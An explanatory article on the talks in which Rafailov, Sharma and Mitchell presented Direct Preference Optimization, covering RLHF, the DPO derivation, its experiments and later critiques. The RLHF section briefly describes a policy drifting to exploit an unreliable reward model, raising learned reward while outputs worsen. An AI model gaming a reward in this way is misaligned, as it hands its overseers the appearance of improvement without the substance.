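# Rafael Rafailov's Lectures and Talks on Direct Preference Optimization

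## The talks and the training method DPO was meant to simplify

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on human preferences. Its training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which a person has marked the better one. DPO fits the model to these pairs with a classification loss, an error measure used to train a program to tell two classes apart. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, engineers first train a separate network to score responses. They then use reinforcement learning, a form of learning by trial and reward, to push the language model toward high-scoring responses.

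Rafael Rafailov is the first-listed author of the DPO paper. He worked on DPO in Chelsea Finn's laboratory at Stanford with Archit Sharma and Eric Mitchell, and the three gave talks on it, in varying combinations, between December 2023 and June 2024. The talks came after the paper, when other groups had begun to train models with DPO, and they include answers to sceptical questions. By spring 2024 the speakers were warning students that long training with DPO can raise the learned reward while the responses get worse, a problem that the earlier conference talk did not cover.

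### The occasions and the speakers

The first of these talks was an oral presentation at NeurIPS, a large annual machine-learning conference, in New Orleans on 14 December 2023. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Paper Awards* (Globerson, Saenko and colleagues, 2023) lists a fifteen-minute talk at 3:50 p.m. and a poster session from 5 to 7 p.m. It also names the DPO paper as one of two runners-up for the outstanding main-track award, in a year with 13,300 submissions. Finn, a co-author of the DPO paper, sat on the awards committee, and the organizers write that they took conflicts of interest into account.

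SlidesLive, a conference recording service, has a video under the paper's title, *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Latent Space's podcast episode *NeurIPS 2023 Recap* (2023) also includes the audio. The podcast's hosts then went to the poster hall and recorded about ten minutes of explanation and questions.

Only Mitchell identifies himself at the oral, so the other two speakers' identities are inferences. He opens by giving his own name and those of his two colleagues, and then explains RLHF. A second speaker derives the DPO loss, and a third presents the experiments. The hosts of Latent Space labeled the whole oral as Rafailov's and the poster session as Sharma's, which doesn't show who gave which part of the oral. The second speaker is probably Sharma, because he gave the same derivation at Stanford four months later, again straight after the background on RLHF. The explanation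 at the poster also follows the oral's derivation almost step for step, and the person giving it refers to Rafailov in the third person, so the hosts' label for that session is probably right. If Sharma was the second speaker, Rafailov presented the experiments.

The longest of the talks is a guest lecture in CS234, Stanford's course on reinforcement learning. Stanford's *Lecture Materials* credit all three speakers with a part in Lecture 9 and include a separate set of DPO slides. The lecture almost certainly took place on Monday 29 April 2024. Recall's *Stanford CS234 I Guest Lecture on DPO* (2024), a machine-made summary of the video, begins with a reminder about a midterm exam on the coming Wednesday, and the spring 2024 calendar in Stanford's *Course Description & Logistics* has the midterm on Wednesday 1 May and the ninth class meeting two days before it. The video was public by 1 November,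 the date on Recall's summary. The summary is fairly reliable on the order and substance of the lecture, but its wording can't be trusted because the software garbles even the names of the algorithms.

Sharma and Rafailov spoke without Mitchell in June 2024 at an event for AI researchers, founders and practitioners hosted by the venture capital firm Scale Venture Partners. Basta, Abram and Kaufmann (2024) published the video and a page of highlights on 20 June in *New ideas in AI*. The host's highlights are enthusiastic and focus on computing costs and business adoption. They call the DPO paper an "Outstanding Paper", although it was a runner-up.

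The paper was also in the program of *The Many Facets of Preference-Based Learning*, a workshop that Saha, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues organized at ICML, another machine-learning conference, in summer 2023. Mitchell covered both the classic method and DPO in a talk at MIT, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Sharma was still teaching the subject at Stanford in 2026, in a lecture titled *The Post-Training Frontier*.

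### RLHF, step by step

Mitchell began the oral by comparing two OpenAI models, GPT-3, which had excited researchers, and ChatGPT, which prompted his grandmother to text him. He said RLHF was the main difference between them. In the Stanford lecture, the speakers said researchers had applied reinforcement learning to language models for years. According to Recall, they said it eventually succeeded because ChatGPT's developers started with a pre-trained model that already had the skills they wanted, so fine-tuning only had to bring them out.

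A diagram by Mitchell, which a lecturer at UT Austin reproduced in course slides, numbers the steps from 0 to 3. In step 0 the model learns to predict text from more than a trillion tokens, or word fragments. In step 1 engineers fine-tune it on demonstrations, which are prompts with human-written answers. The resulting model, called the reference model, behaves reasonably well and serves as a fixed point of comparison for the rest of training. DPO merges steps 2 and 3.

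The second step turns human comparisons into a reward. For each prompt *x*, engineers sample two responses from the reference model and ask a person which is better. The result is a triple of the prompt, the winner *y_w* and the loser *y_l*. The Stanford lecturers advised spending the labeling budget on many prompts with few responses each, because the gain from more responses per prompt levels off quickly.

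The lecturers objected to asking people for scores out of ten because people are not calibrated to one another, so one person's seven may be another's five. They added that comparing two texts takes less mental effort than placing one on an absolute scale, and so yields better data. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who teaches a course on RLHF, cites practical experience in *Life after DPO*, noting that training on scalar scores did not work but training on pairwise preferences did. A single comparison doesn't record how much better the winner was, but the pipeline recovers some of that information statistically, using a model of choice from the 1950s.

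The Bradley–Terry model assumes that every response has a hidden reward *r*, and that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y_w preferred to y_l | x) = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

In the model, two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is one unit higher has about a 73% chance, and one whose reward is two units higher has about an 88% chance. The more consistently labelers prefer one response, the larger the estimated gap in reward.

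To find the rewards, engineers train a network, the explicit reward model, to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. That amounts to minimizing this loss:

Loss = −(average over the preference data of) log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

A pair adds about 0.31 to the average loss if the network scores the winner one unit above the loser, and about 1.31 if it scores the winner one unit below it. This is an ordinary supervised problem with no reinforcement learning, and Mitchell described it to the NeurIPS audience as binary classification.

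The formula depends only on differences in reward, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. The preference data therefore cannot determine the absolute level of the reward for any prompt, which matters a good deal for DPO. The CS234 class covered this point just before the guests spoke, along with the warning that multiplying the rewards by a negative number reverses every preference.

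A question at the end of the lecture also brought out a limit of the model. Suppose most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No assignment of rewards can reproduce that pattern, because A would need a higher reward than B, B than C, and C than A. A similar problem arises when groups with conflicting tastes contribute to the same data. According to Recall, the speakers suggested giving up on rewards in such cases and searching directly for a policy that wins the most comparisons against a rival policy. Standard RLHF and DPO both make the Bradley–Terry assumption, so neither has an advantage here.

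**Step 3: from a reward to a policy.** The policy is the language model under training, seen as a probability distribution π over responses to a prompt. It starts as a copy of the reference model, π_ref. The aim is to shift probability toward responses with high reward without letting the policy wander too far from where it began:

maximize: (average of r(x, y) over responses y drawn from π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

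The second term is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference model's. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ). The coefficient β sets how heavily this movement is penalized. A response that has become ten times as likely as it was under the reference model adds a penalty of about 2.3β, so at β = 0.1 it needs roughly 0.23 units of extra reward to offset the penalty. The policy hardly moves when β is very large, and when β is close to zero it concentrates its probability on whatever the reward model scores highest.

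Mitchell explained that the penalty is needed because the reward model is trained on people's labels of samples from the reference model, so its scores for very different text are unreliable. A policy that drifts far enough from the reference model will find responses that the reward model scores too highly. At the poster, Sharma said more bluntly that reward models are trained on very little data and are easy to exploit. A larger reward model has the same problem. The Stanford lecturers gave the example of preference data about pets, which can't teach a reward model of any size about quantum field theory.

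The lecturers told students that the right amount of divergence depends on the data, and that practitioners usually prefer less of it to preserve the model's performance on other benchmarks. In the discussion that followed, speakers called the penalty a fairly crude approach and raised the possibility of a method that tracks how uncertain the reward model is about each response.

### Why PPO was the part to remove

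When DPO appeared, engineers typically optimized the objective in step 3 with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). In each round, they sample new responses from the current policy, score them with the reward model and subtract the KL penalty. Another network, the value function, predicts the policy's expected score. PPO then makes responses that score above the prediction more probable and the others less probable, while limiting how much each update can change the policy. A typical setup runs four networks (policy, reference model, reward model and value function), and the reward model alone is often about as large as the language model.

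Mitchell showed the NeurIPS audience a diagram of the PPO step alone to illustrate its many moving parts. In Latent Space's poster-hall audio, Sharma said that PPO required heavy sampling and an extra value function, and that it took "a lot of magic trickery" to get working. The Stanford lecture traced DPO to the group's own struggle to make PPO work on particular research problems.

Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* that in May 2023 many other groups were also failing to reproduce RLHF in the open, and that most of the supposedly aligned models available had only been fine-tuned on demonstrations. DPO was simpler, but he adds that it took people until about the autumn to find the data and settings that made it work.

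One existing way to avoid reinforcement learning was "best of n" sampling, in which a user draws several responses from the model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. The CS234 instructor told the class that this does well, though generally not as well as PPO. It still needs a reward model, and it multiplies the computation needed for every answer because the language model itself never improves.

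### The origin of the idea

When a visitor to the poster asked how the group had come up with DPO, Sharma said they had been looking at the equation for the optimal policy, the one that does best on the KL-penalized objective for a given reward, when "Rafael did a bit of algebra." The equation expresses the policy in terms of the reward. Rafailov solved it for the reward instead, and the group saw that they might be able to skip reinforcement learning. Sharma described the wider motive as statistical, because there is a lot to gain from removing one step when a procedure learns three things in sequence.

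Rafailov said Finn told them to hurry because somebody else might publish the idea first or it might lose relevance. They produced the paper in the three weeks before the NeurIPS deadline and posted it on 29 May 2023.

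## How the talks derive DPO and argue for it

The derivation of DPO starts from the KL-penalized objective, which has an exact solution. Sharma went through the steps in the same order at the poster in December 2023 and at Stanford the following April. The solution was already known, but the group used it in a new way. In *Lecture 8*, slides for a later edition of CS234 that teach the same derivation, Brunskill (2026) credits the solution to prior work.

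### From reward to policy and back

For any reward *r*, the policy that does best on the objective is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(r/β), where r is the response's reward. It then divides each product by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. Physicists call such a sum a partition function, and Sharma pointed out that the formula is the Boltzmann distribution from physics.

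No policy does better than π*, because for any policy π the objective equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only if π and π* are identical.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, multiplying each probability by exp(reward/β) gives 0.5, 0.815 and 1.478, and Z is their sum, about 2.793.

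| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Optimal probability | Log of optimal ÷ reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.179 | −1.027 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.292 | −0.027 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 0.529 | 0.973 |

The optimal policy favors C but still gives A and B almost half of the probability. Its average reward is 1.350 and its KL penalty is 0.323, for a score of 1.027. A policy that always answered C would have a reward of 2 but a penalty of 1.609, so its score would be 0.391, below the reference model's 0.7.

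Nobody can compute Z(x) for real text, because the sum has a term for every possible response, and a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has around 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens. The formula therefore describes the best policy but doesn't give engineers a practical way to obtain it, so they had used PPO.

Rafailov's "bit of algebra" was to take logarithms and solve the same equation for the reward:

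r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The reward still contains Z(x), which is still intractable. But the loss for training a reward model depends only on the difference between the winner's reward and the loser's. Both are responses to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and subtraction removes it. In the table, the log ratios for A, B and C rise in steps of exactly 1, as the rewards do, but each is below the true reward by log Z, which is 1.027. The policy preserves every difference in reward but not the absolute level, which preference data could not have determined anyway.

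The last step is to put this difference into the Bradley–Terry loss, with the policy under training, π, in place of π*:

Loss = −(average over the preference data of) log σ( β log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

This is the DPO loss. Brunskill's slides present it as a loss on reward functions plus a transformation between reward functions and policies, which together give a loss on policies. Each training pair requires only four numbers, the probabilities of the two responses under the policy and under the reference model. A language model gives these directly, since the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Training needs no fresh samples, reward network or value function.

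### Why the language model is "secretly a reward model"

The implicit reward is β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ). It is positive when the policy gives a response a higher probability than the reference model does, and negative when the policy gives it a lower one.

At the oral, the second speaker said the key to DPO is that every policy is optimal for some reward. This can be shown by substituting a policy's implicit reward into the formula for the optimal policy. The exponential turns the reward back into the ratio π/π_ref, multiplying by π_ref leaves π, and Z(x) is 1 because the probabilities in π already add up to one, so the result is the original policy. Fitting the implicit reward to the preference data therefore also finds the optimal policy for that reward, in the same operation.

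Rafailov and colleagues prove that the implicit reward can express every kind of preference that the Bradley–Terry model allows. They treat two reward functions as equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt, because such rewards predict the same choices and have the same optimal policy. If β is positive and the reference model gives every response some probability, each class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one that has the form of an implicit reward. In the example, the rewards 0, 1 and 2 belong to the same class as −1.027, −0.027 and 0.973, and DPO would learn the second set.

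One visitor to the poster doubted that "reward" was the right word, since one could write any function in the exponent. Sharma replied that the derivation starts with a given reward and then finds the policy. The visitor still had a point, because even an untrained or badly trained model has an implicit reward and is optimal for it. The theorem establishes that some policy encodes the reward behind people's choices, but whether training on a finite set of comparisons finds that policy is an empirical question.

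### What one training step does

The speakers also explained DPO through its gradient, the direction in which training changes the model. Each step raises the log probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other. The size of the step is proportional to β and to a weight,

σ( implicit reward of y_l − implicit reward of y_w ),

which is the probability that the current implicit reward assigns to the wrong choice.

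With β = 0.1, a pair whose log ratio is +2 for the preferred response and −1 for the rejected one has implicit rewards of 0.2 and −0.1, so the margin is 0.3. The loss is −log σ(0.3), about 0.554, and the weight is σ(−0.3), about 0.426. Before training, when the policy and reference model are identical, every pair has a margin of 0, a loss of 0.693 and a weight of 0.5. If the margin grew to 3, the weight would drop to 0.047 and the pair would hardly affect the model. If the margin were −3, with the rejected response getting the higher implicit reward, the weight would be 0.953.

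The second speaker at the oral said that this slowdown keeps the model from overfitting to the same examples. Rafailov and colleagues report that a simpler method without the weight, which only raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, can make a language model produce meaningless text.

But the loss depends only on the difference between the two log ratios. A pair with log ratios of −1 and −4 has the same margin of 0.3 and the same loss, even though the preferred response has become less probable than at the start. "Up on the good, down on the bad" describes the push from a single pair, but many such pushes on shared parameters can have a different effect.

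### The 2023 experiments

The third speaker, probably Rafailov, began with a test of how well DPO optimizes. The model had to complete the opening of an IMDb film review so that the review was positive. A ready-made sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so success could be measured exactly. In the paper, Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-large, a small model even then, on reviews. They sampled four completions for each of 25,000 openings and ranked them with the classifier, which gave six preference pairs per opening. They then trained policies with DPO, PPO and several simpler methods at different settings, for 22 runs in all. Every 100 steps, they recorded each policy's average true reward and its KL divergence from the reference model.

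DPO obtained the highest reward at every level of divergence. It also beat a version of PPO that received the classifier's own scores instead of a learned reward. This comparison is the most informative in the paper because PPO had the true reward here, so errors in a reward model can't explain why it did worse. The cause had to be PPO's optimization or how well the group had tuned it. At Stanford, the speakers said they had experimented extensively with the baselines. According to Recall, sampling more answers per prompt had helped PPO a good deal by reducing the noise in its learning signal.

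Harder tasks have no true reward, so the group used GPT-4 as a judge to compare each model's summaries of Reddit posts with summaries written by people. DPO won about 61% of the comparisons and PPO about 57%, each at its best sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is. At higher temperatures, PPO's win rate fell sharply, while DPO's fell less. The speaker said the PPO model was almost twice as big, but in the paper both started from the same six-billion-parameter model, GPT-J. He may have been thinking of the dialogue experiment, in which the group tried a larger PPO model that others had released.

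A four-point lead is small and depends on the judge. To check GPT-4 against people, the group had both compare DPO's summaries directly with PPO's. People preferred DPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 54% of the time when the prompt asked for a concise summary, but only 47% of the time with a plainer prompt. With the plainer prompt, it apparently favored longer and more repetitive text than people did. The paper's main results use the prompt that asks for concision.

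The dialogue test used about 170,000 conversations from Anthropic's public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. The group started from Pythia-2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, and first fine-tuned it on the responses that people had preferred. GPT-4 then compared each method's answers with the preferred responses in the dataset. DPO was the only computationally efficient method to improve on those responses, and it roughly matched best-of-n sampling with 128 answers per question. The test doesn't show how DPO compares with PPO, because the group could not get the released PPO model to do better than the untuned Pythia-2.8B.

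The last experiment in the oral tested whether DPO copes less well than PPO with unfamiliar text, since PPO trains on fresh samples from the model and DPO sees only the fixed set of comparisons. The group took the models trained on Reddit posts and had them summarize news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. Both did much worse than on Reddit, but DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO 26%. At a slightly higher temperature, the figures were 31% and 23%. The experiment shows only that DPO's lack of fresh samples did no visible harm for one change of subject within one task.

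### A plea for the whole curve

In the Stanford lecture, the speakers used the IMDb result to criticize how the field compares training methods. Any method can obtain more reward by moving the policy further from the reference model, so a single win rate depends on both how good the method is and how far its user let the policy move. Suppose one method wins 60% of comparisons at a KL divergence of 20 and another wins 55% at a divergence of 5. The second might well win 65% at a divergence of 20.

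The remedy is to train each method at many settings and plot its reward against divergence. A method is better if its curve lies higher, meaning it gets more reward for the same divergence. According to Recall, the speakers thought many papers might be evaluating optimization wrongly because they left out this comparison. The criticism also applies to most of the speakers' own evidence, since only the IMDb experiment, of the four in the oral, has such a curve. The other three use win rates.

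### "It's not a hack"

The speaker ended the oral by listing DPO's advantages. He said it is simple and stable, and needs less compute than PPO by "almost order of magnitude", though he gave no measurements. The most important advantage to him was that DPO is principled and "not a hack", because "you're optimizing the exact same objective."

He called the models other people had trained with DPO its strongest validation, and said that some recent ones matched or beat ChatGPT on broad benchmarks. At the poster, a visitor mentioned Zephyr, and Sharma added Tülu and the instruction-following version of Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral that had come out too recently to be on the poster. In the later Stanford lecture, the speakers said that a few months earlier nine of the top ten models on Hugging Face's leaderboard for open language models had used DPO, that Mistral used only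 DPO to learn from preferences, and that Meta had combined it with other methods in training Llama 3.

Adoption on this scale shows that DPO worked for people other than its inventors, and on far larger models than those in the paper. It is weaker evidence that DPO produces better models than PPO. Few open-source groups could get PPO to run, so a leaderboard of their models contains hardly any PPO-trained ones. The hosts of Latent Space said in December 2023 that the main criticism they had heard was that DPO models did not perform as well.

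When a visitor to the poster said he was looking for trade-offs and couldn't find any, Sharma replied that there were arguments for PPO doing better in some cases, but that the group had not yet seen evidence of it. In their write-up of the June 2024 talk, Basta and colleagues ask whether there is any reason not to use DPO, and answer by quoting the speakers: "just try DPO first." This is sound practical advice even if DPO isn't the better method, because a DPO run takes few resources and PPO is still available if the result is disappointing.

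### When DPO and RLHF are equivalent

Basta and colleagues also call DPO "mathematically equivalent" to RLHF. The derivation supports this under four conditions.

The derivation assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. The substitution removes Z(x) because that model uses only differences in reward. If the choices follow some other pattern, RLHF and DPO both fit the wrong model, and their errors may differ.

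The comparisons also have to cover the responses that matter. If people compared only A with B in the three-response example, the DPO loss would fix the ratio between the probabilities of A and B but put no constraint on C. The optimal policy, which gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529, would have the lowest possible loss, but so would any other policy with the same ratio between A and B. One such policy gives A 0.38, B 0.62 and C almost nothing, and another answers C 99% of the time. In standard RLHF, the reward model would assign C some score, perhaps a bad one, and the KL penalty would apply to C as it does to every response the policy produces. The Stanford lecturers advised collecting varied responses as well as good ones, so that the learned reward doesn't overrate poor text that no one has compared.

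A third condition is that the policy be flexible enough to represent the optimal policy. The theorem covers all possible probability distributions, but a real network can represent only some of them. If the optimal policy is not among these, DPO and PPO may produce different policies, because DPO minimizes errors on the recorded pairs and PPO maximizes reward on the policy's own samples.

Finally, both procedures have to reach their optimum. Sharma told a visitor that PPO's optimization is never perfect, whereas with DPO "you know for a fact that it's an optimal policy." That is true of the implicit reward, since every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward. But the policy is optimal for the reward behind people's choices only if training has minimized the loss and there are enough labels to show how often people prefer each response.

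The equivalence does not cover some uses of RLHF. Sharma said at the poster that John Schulman, the lead inventor of PPO, who was then at OpenAI, had tried DPO and found that it worked. But Sharma said OpenAI might be training its reward models on more than pairwise preferences. A reward model might also use information that the policy lacks. DPO has no obvious way to use such information, because its reward is a ratio of probabilities that the policy and the reference model compute from the prompt alone.

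## Is the implicit reward as good as a separate reward model?

A separate reward model may be better or worse than the implicit one, even without extra labels or information, because two methods that can express the same rewards may still learn different ones from the same preference pairs. In the DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues left open how DPO generalizes to unfamiliar data compared with an explicit reward model.

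By April 2024, people were arguing on Twitter about whether DPO's implicit reward is as good as a separate reward model, and the speakers raised the question at Stanford. They answered with results from RewardBench, a public test of reward models released the month before. According to Recall, they said DPO models held the top four places in one group of tasks, apparently chat or safety, ahead of larger proprietary models. In reasoning, a proprietary model from Cohere came first and DPO models took the next five places. The speakers concluded that an implicit reward loses nothing in generality or capability.

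### How RewardBench scores a DPO model

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) collects 2,985 prompts, each with two responses, one better than the other for a reason people can check. One response might be working code and the other the same code with a bug. The reward model scores each response separately and gets the pair right if the better one scores higher, so random guessing gets 50%. The four main sections cover ordinary chat, trick questions, safety, and reasoning in math and code. A fifth section, which counts half as much, uses older sets of human preferences.

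A DPO model's score for a response is the response's log probability under the policy minus its log probability under the reference model. This is the implicit reward without the factor β, which doesn't change the ranking. Suppose the better response has log probabilities of −50 under the policy and −55 under the reference model, and the worse one has −42 and −40. Their scores are +5 and −2, so the model ranks this pair correctly.

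The ranking had changed by the mid-2024 table, where the top seven models were all explicit reward models, led by ArmoRM with 89.0. The best DPO model, StableLM 2 12B Chat, had 77.4. DPO models still did well on some tests, and Qwen1.5-14B-Chat scored 70.2 on the trick questions, second only to ArmoRM among the models shown. But on the older preference sets, DPO models scored about 41 to 56, while the leading explicit models scored 71 to 75. Some explicit models had an advantage there because they had trained on data from the same sources, but the Starling models had not and also did well.

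Neither ranking isolates the effect of the implicit reward, because the entries also differ in base model, preference data and training. Many of the DPO entries are chatbots whose developers were not trying to build a model that scores responses well.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder, mostly with new prompts and with four responses to choose from. Leading models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original. The 21 models in its table of leaders are separately trained scorers or general language models prompted to act as judges, and none is listed as the implicit reward of a DPO policy. This suggests developers who want the best scorer now build one separately, but the table doesn't directly compare implicit rewards with separate scorers.

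A better score on such a test may not produce a better policy either. Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models, each time starting from the same model, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. A DPO model trained on the same preference data averaged 60.3. The best PPO run beat the DPO model, but PPO generally scored about the same as DPO across reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5. Some high-scoring reward models did little to improve the policy, mainly when they had been trained from a different starting model than the policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after RLHF. The Stanford speakers similarly said that a DPO checkpoint can have high accuracy on preference pairs and still win few comparisons.

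### From whole responses to single tokens

Rafailov's later theory gives a different reason to take the implicit reward seriously. The original derivation treats a whole response as a single choice, but a language model picks one token at a time. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) rederived DPO for token-by-token choices. The state *s* is the prompt and the tokens so far, the action *a* is the next token, and a response's reward is the sum of its tokens' rewards.

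In reinforcement learning, a Q-function gives the total future reward to expect from taking an action in a given state and acting optimally afterward. The value V*(s) measures the prospects in a state before the next choice. With the KL penalty included, the optimal policy is

π*(a|s) = exp( (Q*(s, a) − V*(s)) / β ), where V*(s) = β log Σ exp( Q*(s, a) / β ), summed over all possible next tokens

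A language model calculates its probabilities in the same way. It gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit, then exponentiates the logits and divides by their sum. Multiplied by β, the logits are therefore the optimal Q-function for some reward. The implicit reward for one token is

β log( π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) = r(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s)

where s′ is the state after the token. If writing a wrong number reduces the value from 2 to 0.5 and the token has no reward of its own, its implicit reward is −1.5. Over a whole response the intermediate values cancel, which leaves the total reward minus the value of the prompt. The prompt is the same for both responses, so its value drops out of the loss, as Z(x) did before.

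This means DPO could in principle learn which tokens made a response good or bad (the credit assignment problem), even though people label only whole responses. Rafailov and colleagues tested this on a Reddit post by someone who had been offered $38,000 for an entry-level job. They changed a correct summary to say $250,000 and a management position. The DPO model's implicit reward picked out the wrong salary and the wrong position, while the other tokens kept similar scores. They gave only a handful of such examples and called for larger studies. They also point to DPO's good results on RewardBench's reasoning section, where the right and wrong code often differ by only a token or two.

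The theory also implies that searching for the most probable response under a DPO policy is the same as searching for high reward with the KL penalty included. Rafailov and colleagues tested this with beam search, which extends several partial responses at once and keeps the most probable. They trained Pythia-2.8B at three values of β to summarize Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared the model's summaries of 256 posts with the preferred ones in the dataset. Using five beams instead of one raised the win rate by 10–15%, but with more beams the summaries became far longer and the win rate fell. The gain at five beams supports the idea that the policy's probabilities contain a useful reward, but the decline with more beams shows that this reward is unreliable under heavy search.

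At Stanford, the speakers said that the classical form of DPO doesn't work for control problems, such as moving a robot arm, because these require modeling preferences by regret instead of reward. Regret is how far a choice falls short of the best one available. Two complete responses to one prompt start in the same state, so the one with more total reward also has less regret. Two clips of a robot, however, may start in different states. An arm that starts beside its target and moves slowly may collect more reward than one that starts far away and moves perfectly, but a person judging the movements would probably prefer the second clip. The values of the starting states no longer cancel, so DPO's log ratios track regret, not total reward. Contrastive Preference Learning, a related method by Hejna, Rafailov and others, assumes that people judge by regret, which extends this kind of training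 to control.

### Weaker results on new data

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) provide the best controlled evidence against the speakers' conclusion in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained both kinds of reward from the same base models (Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B) on the same preference pairs, using three training sets and three random seeds for each combination of model and training set. They measured how often each reward ranked the preferred response higher, both on held-out pairs from the same source as the training set and on five other datasets.

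On familiar data the two were about equal, with the explicit reward model ahead in 52% of experiments. On new data it was ahead in more than 90%. The implicit reward was less accurate by three percentage points on average and by seven at most. The results after training on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data show the pattern:

| Base model | Familiar data, implicit | Familiar data, explicit | New data, implicit | New data, explicit |
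|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 70.8% | 70.8% | 59.7% | 64.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 75.3% | 71.7% | 66.3% | 68.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 70.7% | 72.3% | 63.2% | 68.1% |

With Gemma-7B, the implicit reward did clearly better than a separate reward model on data from the training source but worse on new data, so a poor fit to the training source can't explain its weakness on new data.

Lin and colleagues also ran the two Gemma-2B rewards on RewardBench, a fairer comparison than the leaderboard, and found that which one scored higher depended on the training data. The explicit reward model scored higher after training on Anthropic's data (68.5 to 61.6) and on UltraFeedback, a set of comparisons labeled by GPT-4 (69.4 to 63.8). But the implicit reward scored higher after training on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots (60.1 to 56.3).

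The gap also affected the final model. Lin and colleagues had a DPO-trained Gemma-2B generate new responses, labeled them with one of the two rewards and trained the model again. After two rounds, its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward model and to 11.1% with the implicit one.

In the NeurIPS oral, DPO did better than PPO when both moved from Reddit posts to news articles, whereas Lin and colleagues found the implicit reward less accurate after the same change. These results can both be true if PPO optimized a better reward badly, because the oral compared the summaries that two policies wrote, while Lin and colleagues compared how well two rewards ranked existing summaries. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) treats weaker generalization as a drawback of DPO's simplicity, which is a fair reading for models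 of this size. Lin and colleagues tested nothing larger than seven billion parameters and did not train on code or reasoning.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) suggests a mechanism by deriving how one training step on a pair changes the implicit reward of some other response. The change depends on a coefficient between −2 and 2 for each pair of tokens, one from the training response and one from the other response. The coefficient can be negative only if the two tokens differ. The step may therefore do little to raise the implicit reward of a good answer in different words, or may even lower it. An explicit reward model usually adds one layer on top of the network's internal representation of the text. Training that layer moves the scores of texts with similar representations in the same direction, even if the texts share few words.

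### When the policy can't express the reward

A more basic objection is that a real network may not be flexible enough to represent the optimal policy. Gopalan (2025) explained in *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator* that DPO is then misspecified, meaning that the true reward may not be among those it can learn. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives the mathematics. DPO selects the learnable reward whose predicted choices are closest to people's true choices, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. If no learnable reward fits every pair, the choice of pairs to label affects the result even with unlimited labels.

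Gopalan's example has one prompt, three responses and a policy with a single adjustable weight. In a similar case with illustrative numbers, responses A, B and C have true rewards of 0, 1 and −2, the reference model gives each a probability of one third, and β is 1. The policy, with weight θ, multiplies the probabilities of A, B and C by 1, e^θ and e^(2θ), then rescales them to sum to one. Raising B above A therefore raises C even more. People compare only A with B and B with C, but supply unlimited labels for both pairs.

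| Training | A | B | C | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | −0.333 |
| DPO, 90% of comparisons A–B | 0.147 | 0.288 | 0.566 | −0.843 |
| DPO, 50% of comparisons A–B | 0.489 | 0.312 | 0.199 | −0.086 |
| RLHF, either mixture | 0.541 | 0.297 | 0.163 | −0.029 |

With the first mixture, DPO makes the worst response the most likely, although people prefer B to C 95% of the time. A separate reward model that can score each response independently learns the true rewards from either mixture, and reinforcement learning then finds the best policy possible with the single weight θ. That policy still ranks A above B, because no value of θ can rank B first.

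Gopalan proposed adding a term to the DPO loss, which he said removes the effect in his example and can relieve "some, if not all" of the problems. The example proves the failure is possible, but not that it is common in models with billions of parameters. A separate reward model also has limited parameters and may miss the true reward. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (May 2026) treats the equivalence as dependent on an implicit assumption.

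### Pairs that the policy still misranks

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured how often a trained model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. Most of the models they tested did so for fewer than 60% of pairs. On one dataset, Zephyr-7B-DPO ranked 42% of pairs correctly, or 54% when adjusted for length. With perfect optimization, it should have reached about 98% or 99% for typical values of β.

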